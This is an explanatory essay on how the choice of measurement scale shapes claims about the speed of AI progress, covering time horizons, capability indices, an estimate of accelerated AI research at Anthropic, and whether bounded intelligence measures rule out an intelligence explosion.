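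Measuring tasks in hours doesn't avoid the problem. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as those that take 30. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Raising an AI system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

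More data could settle how human time relates to difficulty for AI, but not which unit of ability is right. Like chess ratings, abilities and difficulties can be converted into strengths (e^ability and e^difficulty) without changing any predicted score. Systems with abilities of 1, 2 and 3 are equally spaced on the original scale, but their strengths are 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1, so the second gap is 2.7 times as large as the first.

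## How the choice of scale changes the apparent speed of progress

Suppose an AI system gets 10% of its tasks wrong at first, and its developers cut the error rate tenfold every year. The table shows this progress on three scales. One is the logarithm of the odds, ln(successes / failures), which the models in the last section use to turn a test score into a measure of ability.

| Year | Error rate | Accuracy | Logarithm of the odds of success | Average number of tasks per failure |
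|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90% | 2.2 | 10 |
| 2 | 1% | 99% | 4.6 | 100 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 99.9% | 6.9 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 0.01% | 99.99% | 9.2 | 10,000 |

Accuracy rises by 9 percentage points, then 0.9, then 0.09, so progress seems to stall. The logarithm of the odds rises by 2.3 or 2.4 every year, so progress looks linear. The number of tasks per failure grows exponentially. All three columns are calculated from the same error rates and rank the four years in the same order.

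The scale also affects whether a lead appears to shrink or grow. If a second company follows the same path one year later, the leader's advantage in accuracy shrinks from 9 percentage points to 0.9 and then 0.09. Its advantage stays about the same in the logarithm of the odds, and grows from 90 to 900 to 9,000 in tasks per failure. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this for two developers whose computing power grows exponentially at different rates. If performance never falls as computing power increases, the gap between them eventually shrinks to zero on any score with a maximum, but can last or widen on a score without one. When cheaper models seem to be catching up on percentage scores, the maximum may explain part of the narrowing.

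### Which claims need more than a ranking

The shape of a score curve alone cannot show whether ability is speeding up or slowing down. As the opening section explained, a claim about speed compares gaps between scores and so requires an interval scale. Test scores guarantee only order, because nothing ensures that every question represents the same amount of ability. If a designer puts 60 questions just beyond the reach of current systems, the score will jump when a system passes that level. If the designer instead spreads 60 questions over a wide range of difficulty, the score will rise gradually.

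This applies to sceptics as much as to enthusiasts. The essay *Large language models are not improving exponentially* rejects a gallery of AI-generated images as evidence of exponential progress because linear progress could have looked the same. That objection is fair, but for the same reason the images can't rule out exponential progress.

Many useful claims need only a ranking, so they stay true on every order-preserving rescaling:

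| Claim | What it needs |
|---|---|
| The new system is better at these tasks than the old one | Order |
| AI passed the human baseline in March | Order |
| No system has beaten last year's best score | Order |
| One company is six months behind another | Order and dates |
| One company went from 60% to 80% in half the time another took | Order and dates |
| Progress was slower this year than last year | Interval scale |
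| AI is halfway from its first result to human level | Interval scale |
| The new system is twice as capable | Ratio scale |

A complete standstill is therefore easier to establish than a slowdown, because two results that are equal on one scale are equal on all of them. But an unchanged score is evidence that ability has not changed only if the test still has sound questions that the systems fail.

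The comparison between the two companies is still valid because both covered the same part of the scale. But the scores don't show whether a company moved faster from 80% to 90% than from 60% to 80%, because nobody knows how much progress one range represents relative to the other.

### Two pictures of the same progress

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* applies this argument to the two best-known charts of AI progress. The Epoch Capabilities Index rises in a nearly straight line, while METR's time horizon rises exponentially. The essay describes them as essentially the same picture with a different vertical axis. In METR's data, the horizon about doubles with each additional 6 percentage points of tasks completed, so steady gains in the share of completed tasks would produce exponential growth in the horizon. A model that improved from 50% to 80%, for example,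 would have a horizon about 32 times as long.

The essay suggests that this happens because each step up in difficulty multiplies the time people need, and a less skilled person takes several times as long as a more skilled one. METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast as its outside testers on tasks taken from METR's code, but few people would conclude that they had ten times the ability. If this explanation is right, the logarithm of the horizon is a better measure of ability than the horizon itself, and on that scale the exponential becomes a straight line.

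Measuring ability in hours also leads to the strange conclusion that the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to its successor, Opus 4.6, was larger than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Their horizons were 293 and 719 minutes. The exact figures are uncertain. The newsletter Understanding AI points out that METR's range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, which spans more than two years of progress if horizons double every seven months. But better measurements would not remove the problem, because any quantity that more than doubles in one step gains more in that step than in its entire previous history.

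This is a good reason not to treat hours as units of ability, though it relies on intuition about which advances were large. The Epoch index conflicts with intuition too. The y-axis essay quotes an estimate by Ho and colleagues that GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 by perhaps double the amount by which GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, although many users had felt that the earlier step was larger. Hours are still a sensible unit for deciding how long a job to give a model, provided the job resembles METR's tasks.

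The index's units depend on Ho and colleagues' assumption that a test score rises roughly in proportion to ability unless the test is too easy or too hard, which they approximate with an S-shaped curve. The previous section showed that the choice of curve affects the gaps between systems but hardly changes the broad trend. The y-axis essay accepts this but argues that it is less reassuring than it sounds, because the index has a correlation of about 0.97 with a model's rank.

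A chart of ranks would therefore look much like the chart of the index, although ranks are clearly a bad measure of speed. A company that released one greatly improved model would raise the top rank by one, but splitting the same improvement into 100 small releases would raise it by 100. The correlation shows that a smooth line is weak evidence that the units are equal. It doesn't show that the index is as bad as ranks, since any fairly evenly spread set of scores correlates closely with its own ranking.

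### Tests that follow the models

Test designers want to tell current models apart, so they choose questions near the limit of what those models can do. The y-axis essay considers this a bigger problem than the choice of curve. If ability starts to rise more slowly while new tests cover increasingly narrow ranges of ability, each small improvement moves a system from failing a test to nearly completing it, and scores keep climbing as fast as before. The Epoch index corrects for this by estimating a separate slope for each test, which works only if the curves for all tests have the same basic shape.

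The index's growth appears to have sped up in mid-2024. Around that time, companies began to release reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Designers also released many new tests of mathematics, programming and other multi-step problems, which suit such models. On average, tests from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as those of earlier tests, so part of the acceleration might come from the tests.

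METR's time horizon also began to grow faster at about the same time, but this may not be independent evidence of faster progress. METR combined a collection of very short tasks with another of mostly longer ones, and the speed-up came when models had largely mastered the first collection and were moving on to the second. The essay suggests that both speed-ups may have the same cause.

The essay also says that the evidence is far from conclusive, because a real acceleration in 2024 would produce much the same results. WeirdML, a test of machine-learning skill, showed no acceleration, which fits the essay's explanation, but one test is weak evidence.

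### "Twice as fast"

In November 2026, AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, based on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the main published measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. METR estimates that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models.

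"Twice as fast" here means about twice as many index points per year. Suppose a model gains 5 points in one year and 10 in the next, and every 5 points double its time horizon, as they roughly did when the index began. A one-hour horizon then grows to two hours in the first year and eight in the second. Progress in the second year is twice as fast measured in points, but six times as fast measured in hours, since the gain rises from one hour to six. If a point near the top of the scale represents half as much ability as one lower down, progress in ability did not accelerate.

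Anthropic's safety policy also has a threshold that depends on the unit used to measure progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the threshold is met when progress is twice as fast as its fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In an August report, Anthropic put the speed-up below a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of that report. On November 10, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

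No available scale of ability is good enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. A safety threshold can still work without such a scale, as a pass mark can, if everyone agrees on the measurement beforehand. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common threshold for automated AI research, based on the observed rate of progress, and a shared procedure for measuring that rate. Because estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9, the procedure would also have to specify the details of the analysis. Otherwise, a company could choose the version that suits it.

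The arbitrary unit matters more when people base further estimates on it. Cotra reasons that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more, because computing power also contributes. If better software and more computing power contributed equally before, and only software progress has accelerated, software progress must be three times as fast to double the total. She assumes that finding better software depends about equally on labour and on computing power for experiments, so labour must have sped up by three squared, or nine times. Her own range is four to nine times, which she raises to about ten because new ideas get harder to find.

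The same arithmetic turns METR's lowest figure, 1.1, into a labour speed-up of 1.4 times and its highest, 2.9, into 23 times. Cotra calls her estimate very uncertain, but notes that it is close to the 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic's staff informally report. Those reports give it some support from outside the index, though people can easily misjudge their own productivity.

### Measures with their own units

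One reply to the argument is that some quantities have natural units. For example, we can say without a statistical model that a person who runs 100 metres in 20 seconds is about half as fast as a professional sprinter. Tasks per failure is natural in the same way, and Ord notes that engineers have a standard version of it, the mean time between failures.

But the error rates in the worked example can be expressed in several natural units. The next table assumes that mistakes are independent and that a single mistake ruins a job.

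| Year | Errors per million scans | Jobs of 100 steps completed without an error | Longest job with a 50% chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 0.003% | 7 steps |
| 2 | 10,000 | 37% | 69 steps |
| 3 | 1,000 | 90% | 693 steps |
| 4 | 100 | 99% | 6,931 steps |

A hospital that reads a million scans a year avoids 90,000 errors with the first improvement and only 900 with the last, so progress did slow for its patients. An employer with 100-step jobs would have found the system useless in the first year and seen the largest gain between the second and third. Progress was exponential throughout for someone who wants to hand over increasingly long jobs.

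Fogelson and colleagues make the same point with two software engineers. One checks the AI's code every few hours and cares how often it is right, which can't exceed 100%. The other wants the AI to work alone for as long as possible. They conclude that the right measure depends on what people value. This approach works well when the purpose is clear, but the speed of progress then depends on the purpose, so it doesn't give a single speed for ability in general.

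Money might provide a single measure across many uses of AI. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in the part of 2026 he covers. Dollars have a true zero, so changing the units can't remove this acceleration.

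The meaning of the acceleration in total revenue is less clear. Todd points out that OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so total revenue growth sped up as Anthropic's share increased. For example, if one company earns $100 million and grows 3.5-fold every year, and another earns $10 million and grows tenfold every year, their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, although neither company's growth has accelerated.

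Revenue also depends on prices, competition and how quickly customers change their habits. Time saved has similar complications. The y-axis essay notes that while time horizons rose from about one hour to five, METR's studies of software engineers found effects ranging from a 20% slowdown to a 20% speed-up. The essay still considers economic figures the least bad summary of AI progress, because people care about them directly. That seems right for questions about AI's effects, but economic figures lag behind changes in ability, and a flat line could mean that companies have not yet learned to use what the models can do.

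### When several measures bend together

Agreement between several tests is better evidence of a change in speed than any single curve. A distorted scale stretches particular ranges of scores, regardless of when models reach them, so it could explain why one test's curve bends upwards at 60%. But if five unrelated tests bend upwards in the same month, one at 20%, another at 45% and the rest at other scores, each scale would have to be distorted at the score models had reached that month. A real change in the models is a much simpler explanation.

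Agreement between measures is good evidence about the pace of progress only if the measures are independent. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites METR's finding that time horizons double at broadly similar rates across nine domains. This shows that progress is not confined to one kind of task, but it is weak evidence that ability grows exponentially, because all nine results use human working time as the unit and would share any distortion it introduces. The Epoch index and METR's horizon may also share a distortion if test designers everywhere started writing the same kind of test in 2024.

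Good evidence that progress has sped up would come from tests by different designers, with questions that stay the same throughout, together with outcomes such as revenue or completed research. METR looked beyond benchmarks at Anthropic, but the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot judge how independent that evidence was. A clear bend in many measures would show that progress had sped up, but one would still have to choose a unit to say that its speed had doubled.

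Physicists once had a similar problem with temperature. Mercury and alcohol expand slightly differently, so thermometers that agree at two fixed points give slightly different readings between them. Physicists settled on a common scale only after a long interplay of theory and measurement. The y-axis essay expresses hope for something similar for AI but argues that it will be harder, because the thermometers differed by small amounts, while progress in AI looks linear on some measures and exponential on others.

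### What a cap does to the curve

A cap can make progress appear to slow even if everyone agrees on the unit. Suppose an AI system's results on five tasks double every year, starting in the first year at 80%, 40%, 20%, 10% and 5% of the average human result. The table shows the mean of the five scores under three scoring rules. The middle column assumes that experts do four times as well as average people on every task.

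| Year | Capped at the average human | Capped at the expert | Average human as 100%, no cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 8% | 31% |
| 2 | 50% | 16% | 62% |
| 3 | 68% | 31% | 124% |
| 4 | 84% | 50% | 248% |
| 5 | 96% | 68% | 496% |
| 6 | 100% | 84% | 992% |
| 7 | 100% | 96% | 1,984% |

With the cap at the average human, the yearly gains are 19, 18, 16, 12 and 4 points, then zero. The curve bends gradually because the tasks reach the cap one after another, which makes the effect of the scoring rule look like a natural slowdown. Between the third and fourth years, this curve is slowing down while the one capped at the expert is still speeding up. Fitting an S-shaped curve to each would put the turning point about two years later for the expert cap, although both curves describe the same system.

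The cap guarantees that the score levels off at 100% once the system reaches human level on every task. The plateau would look the same if the system's results had stopped improving in the sixth year. The next model to take ARC-AGI-3 cannot score higher than GPT-6.2 Astra, which has already scored 100%, so its score will not show any further improvement.

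## Whether a bounded measure rules out an intelligence explosion

A cap on a score makes progress appear to stop whatever the system does. But suppose the limit belongs to intelligence itself, so that no possible agent could exceed some highest value. Hutter, who helped define the universal intelligence measure, asks whether machine intelligence could still explode. The argument that it could not has three premises:

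1. Intelligence is what the universal intelligence measure measures.
2. That measure has a maximum, the value of the ideal agent AIXI.
3. An intelligence explosion needs growth without limit.

If all three are true, there can be no intelligence explosion. Hutter accepts that the maximum seems to imply this at face value, but gives reasons to doubt it.

### Games with a best possible player

Hutter imagines a world that consists only of tic-tac-toe games. Intelligence in that world means winning when possible and otherwise not losing. Programs can learn an optimal strategy by playing against themselves, and no player can be more intelligent than a program that has learned one.

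Chess also has an optimal strategy, which is to search every line of play to the end of the game. This takes far too much computation, so in practice programs can keep improving without ever reaching the maximum. Hutter suspects that the universe contains enough matter to build a perfect chess player, but probably not a perfect Go player.

The maximum on Legg and Hutter's measure of general intelligence comes partly from the way the measure limits rewards. An agent that doubled its points every year in a game with no top score would still have a value below 1. Hutter says that the real world is vastly richer than chess and the true scale of intelligence may have no upper limit.

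### A change of units

A simple rescaling removes the maximum. If I is a chess program's intelligence on a scale where perfect play is 1, the rescaled value is:

rescaled intelligence = 1 / (1 − I)

This rescaling turns 0.9 into 10, 0.99 into 100 and 0.999 into 1,000. Hutter imagines a program whose intelligence rises steadily on the original scale and reaches 1 on a particular date. The rescaled value goes to infinity on that date, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense, although the program plays exactly the same games whichever scale is used.

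Hutter doubts that a real intelligence explosion would accompany an infinite score on a rescaled measure. He finds the original scale more plausible, because adding 0.001 to a program's score should make it only slightly more intelligent, and a program at 1 should be 1,000 times as intelligent as one at 0.001, not infinitely more.

This reason assumes that equal steps on the original scale are equal steps in intelligence, which is what one would have to show. If I is the share of games that a program does not lose, an increase from 0.500 to 0.501 hardly changes its record, but an increase from 0.998 to 0.999 halves its losses. The rescaled number is no better as a measure of intelligence, because it gives an infinite score to anyone who never loses at tic-tac-toe.

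The rescaling keeps every ranking, so a maximum of 1 cannot by itself show that growth must be modest. The same rescaling works for universal intelligence if AIXI's value replaces 1. Programs can approach that value without reaching it, so their rescaled scores would all be finite, and none would be the highest.

The measure also leaves out speed, because it counts rounds of action and reward rather than seconds. A system that makes the same choices as a team of scientists, but 1,000 times as fast, has the same universal intelligence as the team, even though it could do a century of their thinking in about five weeks. Hutter calls a rapid increase in computing resources a "speed explosion" and distinguishes it from an intelligence explosion, though the distinction might matter very little to people living through a speed explosion.

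### How much room an explosion needs

The weakest premise is that an explosion needs unlimited growth. A singularity does, but an explosion in Hutter's sense needs only enough room on the scale above the human score. If people score 0.01 on a scale that ends at 1, a system that starts at their level and doubles its score every month reaches 0.64 after six months. That is 64 times the human score, although the system can't double its score again.

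Where people fall on the scale therefore matters more than whether it has a maximum. The table compares systems with people in two ways. The last column divides the human score's distance from the maximum by the system score's distance from it.

| Human score | System's score | System's score / human score | Human distance from 1 / system's distance from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 99 | 99 |
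| 0.9 | 0.99 | 1.1 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 0.999 | 1.11 | 100 |

If people score 0.01, the system is far ahead by either comparison. If they score 0.9, no system can score more than about 1.11 times as high, but its shortfall from a perfect score can still be 100 times smaller. Whether that counts as an explosion depends on how much the shortfall matters. It matters far more when the score is the share of aircraft that land safely than when it is the share of crossword clues solved.

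Nobody knows where people fall on the scale of universal intelligence. Hutter thinks they are probably far from the top. People are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs more intelligent than worms, and he sees no good argument that the sequence should end close to us. But he can't rule out that people are already "near-optimal goal achievers", since behaviour that once seemed irrational has often turned out to suit the person's goals. In that case, machines with enormous computing power would be more intelligent than us, but we could still understand what they did by recording it and following it in slow motion.

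Even a tiny lead near the top could have large effects. Hutter suggests that in a society of agents close to AIXI, a minute advantage might decide which of them survives or gains power, much as a split second decides a race. He admits that the analogy is weak, but the point is more convincing if the contests are repeated. A player with a 51% chance of winning each round has about a 98% chance of being ahead after 10,000 rounds. If whoever is ahead then takes the whole prize, an advantage of two percentage points almost guarantees winning it, but if the players share the prize in proportion to rounds won, the stronger player gets only about 51% of it.

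### When measures agree about a singularity

The previous section showed that progress can be linear on one scale and exponential on another. Ord points out that claims about singularities are less sensitive to the choice of scale. He calls two measures "similar" if neither can grow without limit unless the other does too. Chess ratings and playing strength are similar because a rating is the logarithm of strength, so it grows without limit if strength does. If strength became infinite on some date, the rating would become infinite on the same date.

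A bounded measure and an unbounded one can lead to different conclusions about the same system. Ord's example is the average time a system works between failures. Suppose each task takes an hour, and the share of tasks the system completes correctly rises by one percentage point a month, from 90% to 100%. The average time between failures rises from 10 hours to 100 hours over the first nine months, and then grows without limit as the system reaches 100% and stops failing.

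| Month | Tasks completed correctly | Average hours per failure | Logarithm (base 10) of those hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10 | 1 |
| 5 | 95% | 20 | 1.3 |
| 9 | 99% | 100 | 2 |
| 9.9 | 99.9% | 1,000 | 3 |
| 9.99 | 99.99% | 10,000 | 4 |
| 10 | 100% | infinite | infinite |

The last two columns both have a singularity in month 10, as similar measures must. The percentage rises in a straight line to its maximum. The calculation is the same as Hutter's rescaling, but here the rescaled number has an ordinary meaning.

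Ord describes this with a distinction from physics. In Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole, a quantity became infinite at the event horizon, the boundary from which nothing can return. Physicists took decades to establish that this was a "coordinate singularity", which disappears in other coordinates. The singularity at the centre of the black hole is "essential", because it remains in any coordinates. The infinite time between failures is like the singularity at the event horizon. The system does stop making mistakes on these tasks in month 10, but it does not acquire infinite ability.

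A narrow measure could also go to infinity while a system remained worse than people at some things. Ord considers a singularity in "effective compute", which combines the amount of computing power with how efficiently software uses it. Even unlimited effective compute might not make a system good at work whose quality no program can check, because much recent progress has come from training on tasks with checkable answers.

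A singularity is hard to predict even when similar measures agree. Suppose a measure of intelligence grows by 10% in the first month, 20% in the second, 30% in the third and so on. It grows about 310-fold in the first year and its growth rate keeps rising, yet it is finite on every date. Ord shows that, without strong assumptions about what happens later, past data cannot establish whether growth will reach a singularity.

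### What an infinite time horizon would mean

METR's time horizon, the length of tasks that an AI system completes at a given success rate, could also become infinite even if the system's intelligence is limited. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* explains that if a system succeeds at least 80% of the time on every task that human experts can do, its 80% time horizon is infinite by definition. If developers ever build such a system, the horizon will have grown faster than exponentially on the way.

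A time horizon that grows exponentially never becomes infinite. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites METR's estimate that the longest horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023. Ten years of growth at that rate would multiply the horizon by about 240 million, but it would still be finite.

The forecasters behind AI 2027, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, therefore gave substantial weight to a model in which each doubling is easier than the last. They defend it in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. In a version simplified to calendar time, the horizon becomes infinite after:

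time = first doubling time / (1 − d)

Here d is the length of each doubling as a fraction of the previous one. If the first doubling takes 5 months and d is 0.9, the later ones take 4.5 months, 4.05 months and so on, and infinitely many fit into 50 months. If d is 0.95, infinitely many take 100 months. If d is 1, growth is exponential and no finite period contains infinitely many doublings.

As the critic titotal pointed out, the current horizon does not appear in the formula, so a system that can handle only 15 nanoseconds of human work would reach an infinite horizon on the same date as one that can handle 15 minutes. The forecasters reply that a system with a shorter horizon should also start with a slower doubling. That correction is sensible, but the date still depends heavily on d, which they set mainly by judgment and say is highly uncertain. Recent doublings have been faster than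 the 2019–2025 average of 196 days, but a single switch from one exponential to a steeper one would also explain that, so we can't yet tell from the data which explanation is right. The forecasters agree that the recent speed-up is not strong evidence for their model.

They also describe a thought experiment that shows how little an infinite time horizon might require. Suppose a programmer has a 2% chance of completing a task in the time allowed. A copy of the programmer that thinks 100 times as fast can make 100 attempts in that time. If the attempts are independent and the copy can recognise a success, it has an 87% chance of completing the task. If this holds for tasks of every length, the copy's 80% time horizon is infinite, although it knows no more than the original.

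A system that could reliably do a thousand years of human work would be extraordinarily useful, but an infinite horizon would not show that it was the best possible system. Ord notes that it might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning, if the tasks did not require them, and that another system with an infinite horizon might solve much harder problems with much less computing power.

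### Which quantity is supposed to explode?

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argues that anyone who predicts a singularity should first name the quantity that will grow. Following earlier work, he divides the hypothesis into three parts: a quantity, a claim that its growth will accelerate, and a claim that this will cause a fundamental break in human history. He calls that break the "singularity", so the hypothesis he argues against includes what Hutter calls an explosion.

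Thorstad uses transistor counts to illustrate what goes wrong without a clear quantity. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence grew in proportion, computers became about 33 million times more intelligent, which Thorstad finds implausible. He says anyone who believes it must explain what kind of intelligence grew that much and why more of it would make a machine proportionally better at designing its successors.

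Bounded measures make his demand more pressing. He quotes two defenders of the hypothesis who set their minimum at 100 to 1,000 times human level. If people score 0.01 on a scale that ends at 1, a score 100 times higher is the maximum, and one 1,000 times higher is impossible. The defenders must either have another quantity in mind or give up the figure.

Thorstad argues that exponential growth in computing power has produced at best linear gains in performance, and he cites Elo ratings in chess and Go. For those games, his conclusion also depends on the choice of units, because he uses Elo rather than playing strength and does not defend that choice. He invites his opponents to supply measures that show consistent exponential growth, and METR's time horizon, published a year later, is one. This does not fully rebut his argument, because a longer horizon on software tasks does not necessarily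 bring a proportional increase in the ability to design better AI.

Thorstad's warning about extending curves is easier to accept. Human population grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A well-known model from 1960 fitted this growth to a curve that reaches infinity in 2026. The United Nations projection that Thorstad cites instead has the population levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100.

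### Ceilings below the theoretical maximum

Ord does not expect intelligence to become infinite either. He lists several kinds of ceiling that could stop its growth:

| Source of the ceiling | Why growth might stop there |
|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | Even a perfect reasoner needs experiments to learn about the world and can lose an unbalanced game |
| Available resources | The Solar System has only one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars, and expanding beyond it is slow |
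| Type of hardware | The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows |
| Type of algorithm | The best possible neural network may fall far short of the best program for the same computing power |
| Training data | Data are scarce for many skills, especially those that people cannot put into words |
| The first system | The AI that starts the process may have flaws that stop it earlier |

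AIXI's value is only the first of these ceilings. If another is much lower, it will stop growth before the theoretical maximum has any effect. Two explosions that start from different systems could also end at different levels.

A distant limit barely slows growth at first. In the usual model of growth with a limit, the fraction of the growth rate lost equals the current level divided by the limit. If human level is 1 and the limit is a million, a system at 1,000 has lost 0.1% of its growth rate, and one at 100,000 has lost 10%. Someone who watched the rise to 1,000 would struggle to detect the limit.

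Ord also describes an obstacle to a singularity that does not depend on a maximum. If AI systems design their successors, each round of improvement takes some time, which he calls the generation time. A singularity requires infinitely many rounds within a finite period, so the generation time must shrink towards zero. Ord thinks this very unlikely, because training a model or building a chip factory will always take some minimum time.

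Suppose each round takes the minimum time, one month, and doubles the system's intelligence. There can be no singularity, but after two years the system is almost 17 million times as intelligent as it was at the start. An explosion can therefore happen without a singularity even when the measure has no maximum. Ord adds that progress could be dangerously fast without any change in the shape of the curve. If AI made research ten times as fast, each year would bring as much progress as a decade did before.

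### Can shrinking gains add up?

Walsh (2016) similarly argues in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* that physics limits every thinking machine, for example through the speed of light, and that intelligence may have further limits because of its complexity. He sees no reason to think that people are close to such limits, or that the limits are far above us.

He also gives an example of improvement that never ends but stays bounded. A system starts with an intelligence of 1, gains 0.5 the first time it redesigns itself, and then gains half as much from each redesign as from the one before. Its intelligence approaches 2 but never reaches it, even after a billion redesigns.

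Walsh uses "singularity" in a weaker sense than Hutter does, to mean exponential growth that quickly takes machines orders of magnitude beyond people. He expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years of writing, but he did not expect this kind of growth.

Yampolskiy (2017) replies directly in *The Singularity May Be Near*. He agrees that limits exist but thinks they may be too far away to matter in practice. He also points out that gains can keep shrinking while their total grows without limit. For example, the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … eventually passes any given number.

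Yampolskiy is right about the mathematics, but this sum grows extremely slowly. It takes 4 terms to pass 2, 31 to pass 4 and 12,367 to pass 10. If each term is a year's progress, growth is unlimited but too slow to be an explosion. Ord's analysis shows that the same shrinking gains would produce a singularity if the rounds also became shorter quickly enough. Shorter rounds would not produce one in Walsh's example, because the total stays below 2 even after infinitely many rounds.

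Neither writer has measurements that would show which pattern AI follows. Yampolskiy suggests that a system might get better at finding improvements as it becomes more intelligent, so its gains might not shrink. Walsh in effect answers this suggestion by distinguishing being good at a task from being good at improving at it. The deep learning systems of 2016, for example, recognised speech well but did nothing to improve deep learning. That evidence is out of date because AI systems now do a growing share of AI research, but their contribution so far does not show how long the gains will last.

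### How far above people could a system be?

In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala (2016) considers how the unpredictability of much of the future limits every agent, however intelligent. Small errors in a weather forecast grow until the forecast is useless, and more computing power cannot replace missing observations. In a long study of political forecasting, experts predicted distant events no better than untrained newspaper readers.

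At shorter range, some people do much better than others. Sotala describes a forecasting tournament whose best participants, the "superforecasters", outperformed intelligence analysts with access to secret information. The tournament used a score on which 0 is perfect and random guessing earns 0.5. With guessing as the floor and perfect foresight as the reference point, the results become:

| Forecasters | Original score | Normalised score |
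|---|---|---|
| Other participants, first year | 0.37 | 26% |
| Superforecasters, first year | 0.25 | 50% |
| Superforecasters, second year | 0.07 | 86% |

The second-year figure leaves an AI system at most 14 percentage points to gain, and probably fewer, because even an ideal forecaster could not foresee everything. But forecasting skill can also be measured by how far ahead someone can predict, which has no fixed upper limit. Superforecasters were more accurate about events 300 days away than other participants were about events 100 days away. A system that could forecast three times as far ahead as superforecasters might gain only a few points on questions about the next few months, yet it would have a large advantage in planning.

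Sotala doubts that people are close to the limit of what intelligence can achieve. The size of the birth canal, the brain's energy needs and the speed of nerve signals restrict human intelligence, but they are unrelated to how useful more intelligence would be. It would therefore be a coincidence if the benefits ended exactly at the human biological limit. People also seem to consider only about three causes at once when they imagine how a situation will develop, while computer models can handle thousands of variables.

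He finds no sign that the benefits stop within the human range. In a long-running study of gifted young people, 3.8% of those in the bottom quarter of the top 1% later earned patents, compared with 7.5% of those in the top quarter and about 1% of the general population. In a group selected as the top one in 10,000, 19% did. Schooling and family background may explain part of the difference, and patents reflect interests as well as ability.

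This is reasonable evidence that better-than-human performance is possible, but it doesn't show how much better. The room for improvement over people varies between tasks, from none in tic-tac-toe to a great deal in chess.
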